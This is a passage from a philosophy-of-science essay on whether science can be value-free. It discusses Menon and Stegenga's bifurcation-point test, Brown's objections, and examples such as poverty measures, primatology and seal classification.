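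These objections apply to some inputs more than others. The seal laboratory's staff could run their analysis in two languages and report both results, which would leave little for values to decide. A forager who has recorded only the colour of each mushroom can't leave the question of poison until later, because the information is gone. So limited memory supplies the missing premise, which an arbitrary machine usually does not. Information is also missing when nobody made the observation, though one can sometimes go back and make it.

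*Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* proposes that when a scientific claim contains an evaluative concept, values may legitimately help to support the claim itself. "Garbage fish" might be such a concept. If calling a fish garbage means that it isn't worth catching, one needs a view about what is worth catching to judge whether the claim is true. But someone who only wants to predict which fish local anglers call garbage needs facts about the anglers' values and doesn't have to share them.

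### Would different values lead to incompatible conclusions?

Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, offer a more precise test for the influence of values. They look for "bifurcation points", steps at which people reasoning from the same evidence would reach incompatible conclusions because their values differ. They consider only values that people actually hold, since one could always invent values that would change a conclusion.

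Many conventions pass this test. If two programming languages lead to the same two classes of animals, it doesn't matter that one laboratory chose its language to save time and the other to save money. Henschen separates value judgements from pragmatic and conventional reasons. Brown objects that pragmatic considerations are value judgements too, and no less problematic than other non-epistemic ones. Saving time is a non-epistemic aim, but it is hard to see why that would be a problem when the choice makes no difference to the conclusion.

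The green and grue machines lead to incompatible conclusions from the same evidence, but the two jewellers disagreed because they made different inductive assumptions, not because they had different aims. A choice of machine can be arbitrary, and even disastrous, without being a value judgement.

Brown argues that much of science has to reach conclusions in the short or medium term, so scientists can't always wait for enough data to make the prior probabilities in their models irrelevant. Neth made the same point about emeralds. Even if enough data would eventually make the starting assumptions irrelevant, values that influenced those assumptions can influence the conclusions while the data remain limited. Whether values did influence the assumptions depends on the case. A clear example would be a dogmatic prior that somebody chose for its effects.

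Another defence is that the remaining standards are all epistemic. *why values and science* (2016) notes that since Thomas Kuhn, philosophers have tended to count accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth and fruitfulness as values. But a scientist's passions and moral commitments are not on this list, so one can accept it and still hold that no other values are relevant to choosing a theory.

The boundary is less secure than this suggests. Steel's definition counts a value as epistemic if it promotes the attainment of truths, and Brown points out that political values can do that too. Until the 1970s, most primatologists were men, and their assumptions led to mistaken theories about female primates' behaviour. Menon and Stegenga treat this as an example of the harm that values do. Brown replies that many feminist philosophers see the later improvement as better values replacing worse ones.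 Both accounts may be partly right. Feminist values could have led researchers to look at behaviour others had ignored, and the new observations gave people with other values a reason to accept the new theories.

Defenders can also say that concepts are objective relative to a question, and Menon and Stegenga state this idea clearly. A researcher who cares most about people who can't afford basic goods may measure absolute poverty, while one who cares more about people who have much less than others may measure relative poverty. They will report different numbers, but the reports are compatible as long as the researchers treat the two measures as different concepts. A bifurcation point arises only if both claim to have measured the same thing, "poverty", and contradict each other about it.

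The same reasoning applies to the tigers. "The zoo has one species that interbreeds" and "the zoo has two distinguishable lines of descent" can both be true. If biologists state their definitions, the truth of each full statement doesn't depend on anyone's values. But biologists still have to choose those definitions, and Menon and Stegenga explicitly allow values to influence which terms researchers use and which aspects of the evidence they emphasise. Their version of the ideal therefore keeps values out of conclusions, but not out of the choice of concepts. They can accept much of what Ludwig says about how people choose ontologies while denying that values may decide whether a fully specified claim is true.

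### Acting as if values could be removed

Menon and Stegenga argue that scientists should act as if science should be value-free, though they grant that value-free science may be impossible and even undesirable. Trying to remove the influence of values can be worthwhile even if nobody should want to remove it completely.

Scientists can collect more evidence until people with different standards of proof agree, or word a conclusion more cautiously. They can also develop new methods, as the statistician Ronald Fisher did when he introduced random assignment in experiments. But evidence costs money, some experiments would be unethical, and a very cautious conclusion may be useless to anyone who has to act. Menon and Stegenga use the term "minimal value set" for the values that remain when scientists have done all they can within these limits.

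Scientists can't aim for that set directly, because they don't know in advance which influences they will be able to remove, and new methods keep changing which ones they can. Menon and Stegenga compare scientists to someone looking for treasure in a desert, buried at the reachable spot closest to a large red rock. The rock is beyond a crevasse and covered in snakes, so the treasure hunter can't reach it and doesn't want to, but should still walk towards it.

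An agent could follow this principle when it chooses concepts. It could compare several reference machines and rely only on classes that it would choose with any of them, collect more data when the choice depends on the machine, and keep both of two tied ontologies if it has room. It could also record observations that seem irrelevant to its present aims, in case it or someone else needs them later. Each of these steps would make its concepts depend less on its aims or on arbitrary choices.

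Brown objects that scientists need non-epistemic values to decide when such steps are worth taking. Collecting more evidence about a drug might resolve a disagreement, for example, but patients could die in the meantime. Nobody can tell beforehand which cases are like this, so scientists have to keep weighing values throughout their work. Brown concludes that the principle is better understood as advice on managing values than as a defence of value-free science.

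Menon and Stegenga anticipate this objection and reply that values used in this way limit the research but are not steps in the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. For example, a decision to stop collecting evidence because a disease is spreading affects how much evidence there is, but not what that evidence supports.

This reply works better for conclusions than for concepts. Suppose two laboratories have the same budget, but their staff care about different things, so one spends it on measuring seals' skulls and the other on recording where seals breed. Even if both follow the principle perfectly and everything they report is true, they can end up with different categories of seal, and neither could use code length to show that the other had made a mistake.
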